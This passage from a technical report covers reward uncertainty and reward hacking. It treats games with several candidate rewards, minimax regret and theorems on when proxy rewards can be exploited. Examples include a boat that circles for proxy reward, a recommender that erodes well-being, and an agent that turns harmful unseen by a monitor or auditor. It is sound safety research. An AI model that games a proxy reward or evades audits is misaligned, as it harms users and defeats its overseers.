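With k candidates, each edge carries k possible true rewards. A strategy guarantees c under every candidate if every play it allows has a mean payoff of at least c in all k coordinates. Games with this objective are k-dimensional mean-payoff games. *The Complexity of Multi-Mean-Payoff and Multi-Energy Games* (Velner, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2012) studies them for systems that must respect several limits at once, such as response time and power consumption. Interpreting the coordinates as possible true rewards is this report's addition.

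A one-player game on a graph with two vertices, a and b, shows how much memory the designer may need. The self-loop at a gives a reward of (1, 0), meaning 1 under the first candidate and 0 under the second. The self-loop at b gives (0, 1), and the two edges between the vertices give (0, 0).

| Strategy | Mean payoff, first candidate | Mean payoff, second candidate | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
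| Always cross | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 loop per visit | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 9 loops per visit | 9/20 | 9/20 | 9/20 |
| 99 loops per visit | 99/200 | 99/200 | 99/200 |
| n loops on the nth visit | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Positional strategies guarantee nothing. A strategy that makes m loops per visit guarantees m/(2m + 2), which approaches 1/2 as m grows. No finite-memory strategy reaches 1/2, because its play eventually repeats a fixed sequence of moves. To earn anything under both candidates, that sequence has to include crossings, which earn nothing, so the two averages add up to less than 1. Visits that keep getting longer do reach 1/2, as in Balachander and colleagues' example with two loops, but the player has to count without limit. Velner and colleagues use the same graph with doubled payoffs to prove that infinite memory can be necessary. A designer who knew the right candidate would earn 1,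 twice the most she can guarantee without knowing it.

These figures use the limit inferior. With the limit superior, her mean payoff would be 1 under both candidates. If she makes each stay ten times as long as everything before it, the first candidate's average is at least 10/11 at the end of each stay at a, and the second candidate's is at least 10/11 at the end of each stay at b. If the factor grows without bound instead of staying at ten, both averages repeatedly come arbitrarily close to 1, though never at the same time. The choice of limit made little difference with a single payoff on a finite graph, but here it changes the result by a factor of two.

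The choice of limit also affects how hard it is to decide whether the designer can guarantee c against an opponent who moves the token at his own vertices:

| Strategies open to the designer | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Positional | NP-complete |
| Finite memory | coNP-complete |
| Any, with limit inferior | coNP-complete |
| Any, with limit superior | in both NP and coNP |

Even when the designer can use memory, the opponent needs only a positional strategy. A winning positional strategy for the opponent is therefore a short certificate that the designer can't succeed, so the last three versions are in coNP.

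The limit-superior version is easier because the designer can deal with the candidates one at a time. She follows a strategy that is good for the first candidate for long enough to outweigh earlier payoffs and bring its average close to c, then does the same for the second. The algorithm of Velner and colleagues solves an ordinary mean-payoff game for each candidate, removes the vertices from which the opponent can keep that candidate's average below c, and repeats until nothing changes. It solves at most on the order of kn such games, where n is the number of vertices. A quasipolynomial algorithm for ordinary mean-payoff games would therefore give a quasipolynomial algorithm for this version too.

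For the limit inferior, the hardness proof shows how an opponent can exploit uncertainty about the reward. It starts from a logical formula made of clauses, each a list of three literals such as "x" or "not x", and asks whether some assignment of truth values makes at least one literal in every clause true. In the game, the designer repeatedly names a clause and the opponent picks a literal from it. Each literal has its own candidate reward, which pays 1 when he picks that literal and −1 when he picks its negation. If a satisfying assignment exists, he can always pick literals that it makes true. He then never picks both x and "not x", so a candidate that loses never gains, and some candidate's average falls below zero. If no such assignment exists, any positional strategy for the opponent picks some x in one clause and "not x" in another. The designer can then alternate between those two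 clauses, so that every long-run average is zero.

The number of candidates in this proof grows with the formula. Finding a good positional strategy, or deterministic stationary policy, is hard even with only two candidate rewards, payoffs of −1, 0 and 1, and no opponent. With unrestricted memory, the same one-player problem takes polynomial time. Let x(e) again be the long-run share of steps on edge e. In each reachable component, the designer maximises c subject to Σ x(e)·Tᵢ(e) ≥ c for every candidate Tᵢ and the usual constraints on the shares. In the two-vertex example, the solution gives each loop a share of 1/2 and the crossings a share of zero.

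### Candidates that form a convex set

Often the designer has only partial judgements rather than a short list of possible rewards. For example, they may know that finishing is worth between 5 and 10, or that a crash is worse than a lost lap. These judgements are linear inequalities in the rewards, and together they define a polytope, a convex set with flat faces. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) works with such sets because people find it very difficult to state exact numerical rewards.

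In a discounted decision process, let x(s, a) be a policy's occupancy measure, its discounted frequency of taking action a in state s. Like the discounted edge frequencies on a graph, these numbers are non-negative and balance at every state s:

Σₐ x(s, a) = start(s) + λ · Σ x(s′, a′)·P(s | s′, a′),

where start(s) is the probability of starting in s, P gives the transition probabilities, and the second sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. Any numbers that meet these conditions come from some policy, which takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the total for s. The expected return under a reward r is the sum of r(s, a)·x(s, a), written r·x.

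The designer wants the x with the highest worst-case return:

maximise over x the minimum of r·x over all r with Cr ≤ d,

where each row of C and d states one inequality. To turn this into a single linear programme, fix x and look for non-negative weights y, one for each inequality, such that Cᵀy = −x. For any permitted reward,

r·x = −y·(Cr) ≥ −y·d.

Each such y therefore gives a lower bound on the return. By linear programming duality, the best of these bounds equals nature's minimum, provided that the set of rewards is bounded and not empty. The designer can therefore choose x and y together:

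maximise −d·y subject to Cᵀy = −x, y ≥ 0 and the conditions on x.

This programme has one variable for each state and action and one for each inequality, so she can solve it in polynomial time without listing the corners of the polytope. Upper and lower bounds on just 100 rewards already give 2¹⁰⁰ corners.

The best policy may have to randomise. Suppose there is one state with actions A and B, whose rewards are non-negative and add up to 1. If the agent always takes A, nature sets A's reward to 0. If the agent picks each action with probability 1/2, it expects 1/2 per step whatever nature does, or 5 in total at λ = 0.9. Alternating between A and B guarantees only 4.74, because nature can put all the reward on the action taken second, which is discounted more. Deterministic stationary policies are the corners of the set of occupancy measures, and a single linear reward always has a maximum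 at a corner. The minimum of several linear rewards can peak between corners.

A player can also randomise instead of using memory. In the two-vertex graph, a player who crosses with probability p at every step will, with probability one, spend a share (1 − p)/2 of its time on each loop. For p = 0.02, this guarantees 0.49. The guarantee can fail in some plays, but these have probability zero, so it is sufficient if nature fixes the reward without seeing the random choices.

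Training an ordinary agent on the worst reward in the set can fail for the same reason as training a guard against a single exploiter. In the one-state example, the worst reward gives both actions 1/2, so every policy is optimal under it, including always taking A, which could receive zero under another reward in the set.

### Regret over rewards

Regan and Boutilier argue that the max–min criterion is too conservative. It counts a low return against a policy even when no policy could have done better under the same reward. They use minimax regret instead, which Xu and Mannor also studied in 2009, under the name parametric regret. The regret of x under r is

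max over x′ of r·x′, minus r·x,

and the designer minimises the largest regret over all permitted r.

For example, suppose A pays 1 under both of two candidates, while B pays 0 under the first and 10 under the second.

| Share of steps on B | Worst-case payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The max–min designer always takes A and may miss out on 9 per step. The regret-minimising designer takes B 90 per cent of the time and loses 0.9 per step relative to the best policy under either candidate reward.

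Minimax regret is hard to defend when one possible outcome is disastrous. If B's reward under the first candidate is −100 instead of 0, minimising regret still gives B about 8 per cent of the steps. Compared with never choosing B, this lowers the largest regret from 9 to 8.26, but it also lowers the worst-case payoff from 1 to −7.26. Minimax regret gives a missed gain the same weight as a loss of the same size, so it can lead an agent into unfamiliar situations because the rewards there might be high. A designer who worries about reward hacking would usually want the agent to avoid those situations, at least where the damage would be irreversible.

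Regan and Boutilier mainly use regret to decide what to ask. Their program asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reward for an action in a state is at least b, and each answer tightens a bound. The regret calculation identifies the rewards whose uncertainty matters. In the first version of the example, learning whether B's reward is at least 5 would reduce the regret to zero, while knowing A's reward more precisely would change nothing.

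Computing minimax regret is harder than computing the max–min value. For a single known model, *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) proves that a policy's regret is the expected sum, over all steps, of how far each action falls short of the best available one. But an algorithm that picks the worst reward separately at each step gives nature too much power, because the same action could then have a high reward when the rival policy takes it and a low one when the designer's policy does.

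To keep the reward consistent, Regan and Boutilier alternate between two problems. A linear programme finds the best policy against a short list of rewards and their optimal returns. A second programme finds the reward that gives this policy the most regret and adds it to the list. The procedure stops when the second programme finds no reward that gives more regret than those already on the list. In their experiments, a fairly short list was enough, but each search was slow because it used a yes-or-no variable for every state and action. Letting these variables take fractional values makes the search much faster, but the procedure then gives only a lower bound on the minimax regret.

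A reduction from the partition problem shows that minimax regret is NP-hard to compute. Given whole numbers q₁, …, qₙ, the reduction constructs a process that draws one of n states at random at each step. In state i, the agent chooses between two actions with rewards rᵢ and −rᵢ. The designer knows only that each rᵢ lies between −1 and 1 and that q₁r₁ + … + qₙrₙ = 0.

With hindsight, the best policy earns |rᵢ| in state i. A policy that tosses a fair coin in every state has an expected payoff of 0, so its regret is the average of the |rᵢ|. No policy has a smaller maximum regret, because nature can reverse the signs of all the rᵢ, and any policy's expected payoff is 0 or less for at least one of the two choices of sign. The minimax regret is 1 only if every rᵢ can be 1 or −1, which means that the numbers split into two groups with the same sum. It is therefore 1 for the numbers 1, 2 and 3, since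 3 = 1 + 2, but 8/9 for 1, 1 and 3, which have no such split.

This difficulty disappears when there is a finite list of candidates. The designer first computes the best return vᵢ under each candidate, then finds the smallest ρ for which some policy earns at least vᵢ − ρ under every candidate. The second step is again a linear programme. If the candidates form a polytope, the worst regret always occurs at a corner, but there may be exponentially many corners to check. The max–min problem avoids this search because, for a fixed policy, nature minimises a linear function instead of maximising a convex one.

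### Regret against an unknown opponent

Research on graph games also uses regret, but there the unknown is usually the opponent's strategy, and the designer knows the payoffs. Write V(σ, τ) for her payoff when she plays σ and he plays τ. Hunter, Pérez and Raskin (2018), in *Reactive Synthesis Without Regret*, define the regret of σ as

sup over τ of [ sup over σ′ of V(σ′, τ) − V(σ, τ) ].

She compares her payoff with what she could have earned against the same τ had she known it in advance.

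In their main example, the designer chooses left or right. On the left, the opponent either returns the token, for an average of 0 if this continues, or passes it to a loop that pays 2. On the right, he can hold her to 1/2 or pass the token to a loop that pays 1. A designer who plans for the worst case goes right and guarantees 1/2. The regret-minimising choice depends on what kind of opponent she expects:

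- If he can use any strategy, she always goes left, with regret 1. He might return the token every time she goes left, although he would have let her reach the loop that pays 1 on the right.
- If he is positional, she goes left once, and if he returns the token she goes right from then on. One visit reveals what he will always do there, so her regret is 0.
- If he fixes a sequence of moves in advance, regardless of where the token is, she keeps going left. She gets 2 if the favourable move ever comes up. If it never does, she gets 0 instead of 1/2, so her regret is 1/2.

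The positional opponent is the closest to a fixed unknown reward. Hunter and colleagues use this opponent to represent an unknown environment that does not change, such as a road network where a driver finds out that snow has closed a road only on reaching it. An unknown reward fits this model if the designer sees an edge's payoff after using the edge. Each uncertain edge gets a vertex where nature always chooses the same payoff. In Regan and Boutilier's model, by contrast, acting reveals nothing about the reward, so trying left once would not help.

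An opponent whose sequence of moves is fixed in advance is a suitable model for disturbances that don't respond to the designer. Pérez (2016), in *Regret and Partial Observability in Quantitative Games*, describes an investor who faces two periods of unknown interest rates. Bonds earn 8 when rates are low and lose 2 when they are high, while shares earn 12 or lose 4. Buying bonds in both periods has the best worst case, a discounted loss of about 3.9, but its regret is about 7.8. Buying shares first and then bonds could lose about 5.8, but has the smallest regret, about 3.8.

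The kind of opponent also affects how hard it is to decide whether the designer can keep her regret below a given number. PSPACE is the class of questions an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains both NP and coNP. EXPTIME is the class of questions an algorithm can answer in exponential time. A question is undecidable if no algorithm answers every case correctly.

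| Opponent | Mean payoff | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Any strategy | As hard as an ordinary mean-payoff game | In PSPACE |
| Positional | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Fixed sequence | Undecidable | In EXPTIME if 1/λ is a whole number |

Restricting the opponent lowers the designer's regret but makes it harder to calculate. Against a positional opponent, she has to plan what to find out about him and in what order. If she fixes the size of her memory in advance, the mean-payoff question against a fixed sequence becomes decidable again and is NP-complete. Pérez also shows that, with discounted sums and a fixed sequence, an approximate version of the question is PSPACE-complete for other discount factors.

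The PSPACE algorithm for discounted sums and unrestricted opponents comes from Cadilhac, Pérez and van den Bogaard (2018), in *The Impatient May Use Limited Optimism to Minimize Regret*. It relies on what they call optipess strategies, which are optimistic at first and then pessimistic. The designer starts by playing as if the opponent were helping her. At a vertex v, let best(v) be what she could earn from there with his help and worst(v) what she can guarantee without it. She switches to a worst-case strategy after i steps if

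λⁱ · (best(v) − worst(v)) ≤ R,

where R is the smallest regret she can achieve in the whole game. Discounting shrinks the left side over time, so at some point there is too little left to gain from further optimism.

For example, let λ = 0.9 and suppose she can leave at any time for a loop that gives a reward of 1 per step, worth 10 when she enters it. She can instead hand the token to the opponent, who either returns it, which uses up two steps, or sends it to a loop that makes the attempt worth 30.

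| Attempts before leaving | Regret at not leaving at once | Regret at not trying once more |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.7 | 10.6 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| 6 | 7.2 | 5.6 |

The larger of the two regrets is smallest, at about 7.0, when she leaves after five attempts. The rule also has her leave then, after ten steps, because λ¹⁰ · (30 − 10) is about 7.0. Cadilhac and colleagues prove that optipess strategies always minimise regret. These strategies are also admissible, which means that no other strategy does at least as well against every opponent and better against some. Finding the switching time requires knowing R, so the algorithm guesses a switching strategy and computes its regret.

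### When the reward stays hidden

A hidden reward can also be modelled as a game of partial observation, in which the vertices fall into groups called observations and the designer sees only which group the token is in. Degorre, Doyen and colleagues, in *Energy and Mean-Payoff Games with Imperfect Information*, prove that mean-payoff games of this kind are undecidable, by reduction from the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops) for simple programs with two counters. Their results left some versions of the mean payoff open. Hunter, Pauly and colleagues (2013), in *Mean-payoff Games with Partial Observation*, settled the version that matches the guarantees used here, showing that no algorithm can decide in every case whether the designer can keep the limit inferior at or above a given number.

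A general method for unknown rewards is still possible if nature hides only the choice of reward. With k candidates, nature secretly puts the token in one of k copies of the graph, which differ only in their rewards. The designer can't tell which copy the token is in, but she knows its vertex, so she can track the rewards in each copy separately. This gives the k-dimensional game from the start of this section, which is decidable.

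One of Degorre and colleagues' examples has this form. The designer repeatedly chooses between actions a and b, forever and without observing anything, and a hidden first move decides which of the two gives a reward of −1 each time she uses it. Alternating between them guarantees an average reward of −1/2, and no strategy guarantees more when the long-run average is defined as a limit inferior.

The problem is easier if the designer sees the payoffs. In the two-vertex graph, taking the loop at vertex a once gives a payoff of 1 or 0, which reveals the right candidate, and she can then earn 1 per step forever. In larger games, she keeps a list of the candidates that fit what she has seen. The list can only shrink, so the problem remains decidable, although the number of possible lists can be exponential in k. She may still fail to learn the reward safely if the only edge that would reveal it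 leads somewhere she can't leave. Degorre and colleagues prove more generally that partial-observation mean-payoff games are EXPTIME-complete if the designer always sees the payoffs, even when the opponent keeps making hidden moves.

The undecidable case requires both that the payoffs are hidden and that the opponent can keep making moves the player can't see. The true reward for the same visible action can then change during play without her noticing. This could represent a user whose wishes shift, or an agent that switches to harmful behaviour that looks the same to the monitor. A fixed true reward from a finite list of candidates does not by itself make the problem undecidable, however long the list is.

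An example from Hunter and colleagues, which can be read as an auditing problem, shows how a designer must respond to hidden changes. At each step she either carries on or audits, and each audit loses her 1. Whenever she audits, the opponent may secretly turn bad, and from then on she loses 1 each time she carries on. The next audit exposes him, after which she gains 1 per step forever. If she ever stops auditing, he turns bad at the last audit and her average payoff falls to −1. If she audits once every m steps, he stays honest and her average payoff is −1/m. No finite-memory strategy can guarantee her an average of 0, because she has to keep auditing forever but less and less often, for instance after one step, then two, then three.

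Hidden information can also leave both players without a winning strategy. In another of their examples, the opponent secretly moves to one of two vertices, and each action the designer can take next succeeds at only one of them. The opponent can defeat any given strategy of the designer's by moving to the vertex where her action fails, and she can defeat any given strategy of his by choosing the action that succeeds where he moves. Neither player therefore has a strategy that beats every strategy of the other, although one of them always does when both can see the token.

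Some of these games are still tractable, even though the general problem is undecidable. Hunter and colleagues identify a class in which the first repeated observation determines who wins. Positional strategies based on observations are enough in this class, and if each observation also contains everything the designer could infer from the past, deciding who wins is in both NP and coNP, as in ordinary mean-payoff games. Discounting also makes approximate answers computable, because the game can be cut off after finitely many steps, as in the gap problem.

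## Theorems on proxy rewards without an opponent

In much of the theory of reward hacking, there is one true reward and one proxy, and the agent makes every decision. Researchers study how the true return changes as the agent improves on the proxy. They don't use a hostile opponent or a set of possible rewards to plan for the worst case.

### Hackable pairs

Skalse and colleagues define hackability relative to a set of policies. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable on the set if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected proxy return while lowering the expected true return. Otherwise, they are unhackable. A reward is trivial on the set if all the policies have the same return under it, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank the policies identically. In the three-vertex example with exits to f and g, the discount factor determines which case applies.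 At λ = 0.7 the two rewards are equivalent, because raising the probability of sending the token to f raises both returns. At λ = 0.8 the proxy is trivial, and at λ = 0.9 the pair is hackable.

Equivalent pairs are unhackable, and so is any pair with a trivial member, but neither helps a designer much. If she could write down an equivalent reward she would have no problem to solve, and an agent learns nothing from a trivial one. She might hope for something in between, a proxy that ignores some distinctions but never reverses a ranking. Skalse and colleagues test this hope on a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean and collects a reward for each:

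| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy reward | Result if the robot doesn't randomise |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Unhackable |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Hackable: attic alone beats bedroom and kitchen on the proxy |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Unhackable |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Hackable: attic and bedroom beat kitchen alone on the proxy |

Here, the proxy reward can safely leave out one room but not two. It can also safely ignore differences in the rooms' value, unless the kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms combined.

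The safe cases disappear once the robot may randomise. In the first row, cleaning the attic and the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 2. If the robot instead cleans the attic and the bedroom with probability 0.6 and otherwise does nothing, its expected reward is 1.2 by either measure, so the proxy return rises and the true return falls.

### Why linearity rules out safe proxies

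The same thing happens in every Markov decision process, because the expected return is linear in the occupancy measure.

The argument is shortest when policies may depend on the history. Suppose a pair is unhackable and neither reward is trivial. Then some policy maximises both returns and another minimises both. Suppose the agent tosses a biased coin once, at the start, and follows the best policy with probability p and the worst one otherwise. As p goes from 0 to 1, each return rises linearly from its minimum to its maximum. So for any other policy π, the mixture has the same true return as π at one value of p, say a, and the same proxy return as π at one value, say b. If a is smaller than b, a mixture with p between them has a higher true return than π and a lower proxy return, so the pair is hackable. The case where a is larger than b works the same way. So a equals b for every policy,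 and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

Stationary policies need a different proof, because averaging two policies' action probabilities does not average their behaviour. In a hallway, an agent that tosses a coin once to choose between "always left" and "always right" moves steadily in one direction, whereas an agent that tosses a coin at every step wanders back and forth. A set of policies is open if every policy in it stays in the set after any sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a policy set contains an open set, then any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on the policy set are equivalent on it. The theorem holds for any process with finitely many states, all of them reachable, and finitely many actions, with at least two. The set of all stochastic policies contains an open set, so two rewards are unhackable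 on it only if they are equivalent or at least one of them is trivial.

A version of the boat with only one state makes the geometry visible. At each step the boat circles, races or idles:

| Action | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 5 |
| Race | 6 | 4 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 |

Each policy is a point in a triangle whose corners are the three pure actions. Policies with the same true reward lie on parallel lines, and policies with the same proxy reward lie on parallel lines that run in another direction. One line of each kind passes through any point inside the triangle, and the two lines divide the area around that point into four wedges. Both rewards rise in one wedge and fall in the opposite one. In a third wedge the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls, so a small step into it is a hack. In the fourth, the true reward rises while the proxy reward falls. The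 last two wedges vanish only if the two lines coincide and both rewards increase in the same direction, in which case the rewards are equivalent.

This picture also shows why excluding bad policies does not help. Skalse and colleagues apply the theorem to the set of policies whose return is within ε of the best, for any positive ε, and to the set of policies that take one action in every state with at least some high probability, such as 0.99. Each set still contains a point with room around it for the wedges.

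### Finite sets of policies

If the agent can only use the three corners of the triangle, the wedges might contain no other corner. For example, lowering the proxy reward for circling from 5 to 4 makes it tie with racing. No corner then has a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than another, so the pair is unhackable, though neither equivalent nor trivial. If the agent can randomise, the pair is hackable again, because always circling has a higher proxy reward than racing half the time and idling otherwise (4 against 2) but a lower true reward (0 against 3).

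Skalse and colleagues find such proxies for finite policy sets in general, including the set of all deterministic stationary policies. They gradually rotate the true reward towards its negative and stop as soon as two policies with different true returns have equal returns under the rotated reward. At that point, the rotated reward has not reversed the order of any two policies.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to their statement of this result, which must also require that the policies' occupancy measures do not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a second reward can only agree with the first, disagree with it or be trivial.

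These proxies offer limited assurance during training, because an agent that explores, or a neural network that outputs action probabilities, moves through stochastic policies that the finite theorem does not cover.

### Why the true reward first rises and then falls

Hackability concerns pairs of policies, but not the path between them. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) models the path an agent takes as optimisation pressure increases. The possible occupancy measures form a convex polytope, and optimising a reward means maximising a linear function over it. The path starts at the uniformly random policy, where there is no optimisation pressure, and ends at a policy that is optimal for the proxy, where pressure is maximal. In between, it is assumed to follow steepest ascent, always moving in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest per unit of distance.

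For the one-state boat, the path has two straight legs:

| Point on the path | Circle | Race | Idle | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Halfway along the first leg | 44% | 39% | 17% | 3.78 | 2.33 |
| Idling reaches zero | 56% | 44% | 0% | 4.56 | 2.67 |
| Halfway along the second leg | 78% | 22% | 0% | 4.78 | 1.33 |
| Proxy optimum | 100% | 0% | 0% | 5.00 | 0.00 |

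At first the agent gains proxy reward by idling less, and it spends some of the freed time racing, so the true reward rises too. Once it no longer idles, it has reached an edge of the triangle and can increase the proxy reward only by replacing racing with circling. It loses all of the true reward while gaining the last tenth of the proxy reward.

In general, the first segment of the path follows the direction of the proxy reward, so the true return rises there if the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. The path has to turn each time it meets a face of the polytope, and the new direction may make an angle of more than 90 degrees with the true reward, in which case the true return falls. If the two rewards point in opposite directions, the true return falls from the start, and if the angle between them is small enough, it may never fall.

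*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* also gives an early-stopping algorithm for steepest ascent. Such an algorithm can guarantee that every step it takes raises the true reward, provided the designer knows that the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy. A step at an angle α to the proxy is at most α + θ away from the true reward. If α + θ is below 90 degrees, the step raises every reward the designer considers possible. If the sum exceeds 90 degrees, the step lowers at least one of them, so a cautious designer stops.

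She can calculate α without knowing the true reward, because the cosine of α is the slope of the proxy return along the path divided by its slope on an unobstructed path. In the boat example, after subtracting each reward's average over the three actions, the angle between the rewards is about 71 degrees. The slope of the proxy return falls from 3.74 on the first leg to 0.71 on the second, so α jumps from 0 to about 79 degrees. She therefore stops when idling reaches zero, which is where the true reward peaks along this path.

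Stopping there gives her 2.67, although always racing would give 6. The rule prevents a loss but cannot recover information that the proxy lacks. It also depends on a bound for θ and on the path taken through the polytope. Gradient training of a neural network moves through the network's parameters, so it may take a quite different path.

### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study proxies that depend on only some of the attributes of the world that the designer cares about. She wants to increase all of these attributes, but a resource constraint forces trade-offs between them.

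In their example, a content recommender affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can total at most 100. The proxy contains only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure than well-being.

Suppose the system starts with attributes of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16, and shifts resources evenly towards the first two, which make up the proxy. Utility reaches its maximum of 20 when all four attributes equal 5, then falls back to 16 at 7, 7, 1 and 1. If no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where utility is 14.1. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

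Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because lowering it frees resources for the attributes in the proxy. The resulting loss of utility depends on the minimum and on the shape of the utility function. Their main theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a low enough minimum on at least one omitted attribute to bring utility below any chosen level u, whichever attributes the proxy omits. For every utility level, the set of feasible states with at least that utility must be closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the state far enough in any direction must make it infeasible or undesirable.

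Two examples illustrate the condition. Let x be the proxy and y the omitted attribute, with x + y ≤ 0. If utility is x + y, the agent can trade y for x forever without lowering utility, and the condition fails. If utility is 2 − e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ, each attribute has diminishing returns, and the same trade lowers utility from 0 at x = y = 0 to about −1.1 at x = 1 and y = −1, and to about −146 at x = 5 and y = −5. Unlimited losses require attributes that can fall without limit, so they cannot occur on a finite graph, where rewards are bounded.

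The theorem applies to an agent that fully optimises one fixed proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore consider letting the designer update the proxy or switch the agent off. This does not help against the worst possible agent, which could gain a tiny amount of a proxy attribute while destroying a huge amount of an omitted one, so the designer's best guarantee comes from switching it off immediately.

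The designer can do better if the agent lowers omitted attributes only to raise the proxy. She then includes in the proxy the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resources. In the recommender, an attribute with value s has sensitivity 1/(2s). Revenue and engagement each start with a sensitivity of 0.5, compared with about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the supposedly faulty proxy of revenue and engagement is the right one until all four attributes reach 5. A designer who checks often enough can stop there, or switch to other attributes in cases where their sensitivities still differ.

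If the agent can also hold the omitted attributes constant, repeated updates converge to the designer's optimum. Holding them constant is difficult in practice, since the designer may not be able to list them.

### Effort that the evaluation does not measure

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) gives an economic version of this argument. It adapts a 1991 model by Holmström and Milgrom in which workers neglect tasks that their employer has difficulty measuring. In the adapted model, an AI system's output has several qualities, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The system divides limited effort among all the qualities, with diminishing returns for each.

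Let wᵢ be the true weight of quality i and rᵢ its weight in the evaluation, which is 0 if the evaluation doesn't cover it. The agent behaves as if the weight were

m·rᵢ + (1 − m)·wᵢ,

where m, between 0 and 1, is the influence of the evaluation on its behaviour. Suppose there are two qualities with a true weight of 1 each, the evaluation gives the first a weight of 1 and ignores the second, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. With a budget of 1, the ideal is an equal split, which yields a total quality of 1.41. At m = 0.5 the agent spends 80 per cent of its effort on the first quality and the total is 1.34. At m = 0.9 it spends 99 per cent there and the total is 1.09.

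Wang and Huang describe this distortion as inevitable, but their proof holds only if every quality receives some effort in both the ideal and the actual allocation. Otherwise there may be no distortion. For example, if the first quality is ten times as important, and each quality is the logarithm of 1 plus the effort spent on it, the ideal is to spend the whole budget on the first quality. The agent does the same, so the designer loses nothing.

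They also propose a distortion index, the agent's weight for a quality divided by its true weight. A designer could estimate it before deployment by differentiating the reward model. Qualities outside the evaluation have the lowest index, 1 − m, so the index identifies the qualities most at risk. It is less informative about the others. Wang and Huang claim that the agent puts too much effort into a quality with an index above 1, but this can fail when another quality has a much higher index and absorbs the budget. They assume equal production functions, but even then a ranking by the index matches the ranking of effort only if the true weights are also equal.

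Wang and Huang's result on agents with tools relies on counting. If every tool and every pair of tools adds one quality, 10 tools give 55 qualities and 100 tools give 5,050. An evaluation that covers five qualities per tool then covers 91 per cent of them with 10 tools and 10 per cent with 100. This supports the claim that evaluation becomes harder as agents gain tools. It doesn't establish their conclusion that the damage grows without limit, because the unmeasured qualities could matter very little. They also call the outcome an equilibrium, but the evaluation stays fixed and only the agent optimises.

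### A small average error can hide a large loss

A learned reward can cover everything the designer cares about and still be wrong in places. Training keeps its average error on the data small, but the bound on the agent's loss is 2δ, where δ is the largest error anywhere. The agent can therefore incur a large loss even when the average error is small, which Fluri and colleagues call an error–regret mismatch.

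Even with one state and two actions, a learned reward can have a small average error on its training data and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose a common action has a true reward of 2 and a learned reward of 2, while a rare action has a true reward of 0 and a learned reward of 3. If the rare action makes up one in a thousand of the training examples, the average error is 0.003. An agent trained on the learned reward takes the rare action every time and loses 2 per step. If the rare action makes up one in a million examples, the average error is a thousand times smaller, but the loss is the same. The average error is small on the training data because the old policy rarely took the rare action. On data from the new policy, which always takes it, the average error is 3.

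Sufficient coverage restores a guarantee. If every combination of state and action has a probability of at least d in the data, an average error of e means that no single error exceeds e/d, so the agent loses at most 2e/d per step. With a million equally frequent combinations, however, the average error must be at most 0.00000005 to keep this bound at 0.1 or below.

Some errors also lead the agent straight to the worst outcome. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, generalise the three-state example in which an agent passes through an intermediate state with reward −1 on the way to a goal worth M. They consider proxies that confuse the reward of a state with its value, meaning the future reward it leads to. Up to scale and an added constant, the proxy is

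(1 − β)·reward + β·value,

where β is the degree of confusion. They prove that, for any fixed positive β, an agent that maximises the average proxy reward has a true average of −1, the worst possible, once M is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state small enough.

For instance, suppose M is 1,000 and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with probability 0.01. A round trip takes 102 steps on average, so the best true average reward is about 9.8 per step. The value of the intermediate state is about 979 higher than that of the common state. Even if β is only 2 per cent, the proxy reward for staying in the intermediate state is about 19 per step, relative to the common state, while the round trip averages about 10. The agent therefore stays in the intermediate state and earns a true reward of −1 per step.

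Van Roy's example of the robot and the treasure showed how learning from comparisons can cause this confusion. Marklund and colleagues prove that the confusion can be complete, even with unlimited data. If people compare single steps from the same state, judging each by where it leads, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

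### When the agent's model of the world is wrong

An agent can also have the right reward and the wrong transition probabilities. This matters for agents that plan or train inside a world model, a learned prediction of how the environment responds to actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation by analogy with hacking. Two transition models with the same reward are exploitable if one policy has a higher expected return than another under the first model but a lower expected return under the second.

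Every case of exploitation can be turned into a case of hacking. Suppose π is better than π′ in the real environment, but the world model ranks π′ higher. In the real environment, define a new reward for each state and action as the occupancy measure of π′ minus that of π. The return of π′ under this reward exceeds that of π by the sum of the squared differences, which is positive. So the true reward and the new one rank the two policies in opposite orders. The new reward need not match the world model's ranking of other policies.

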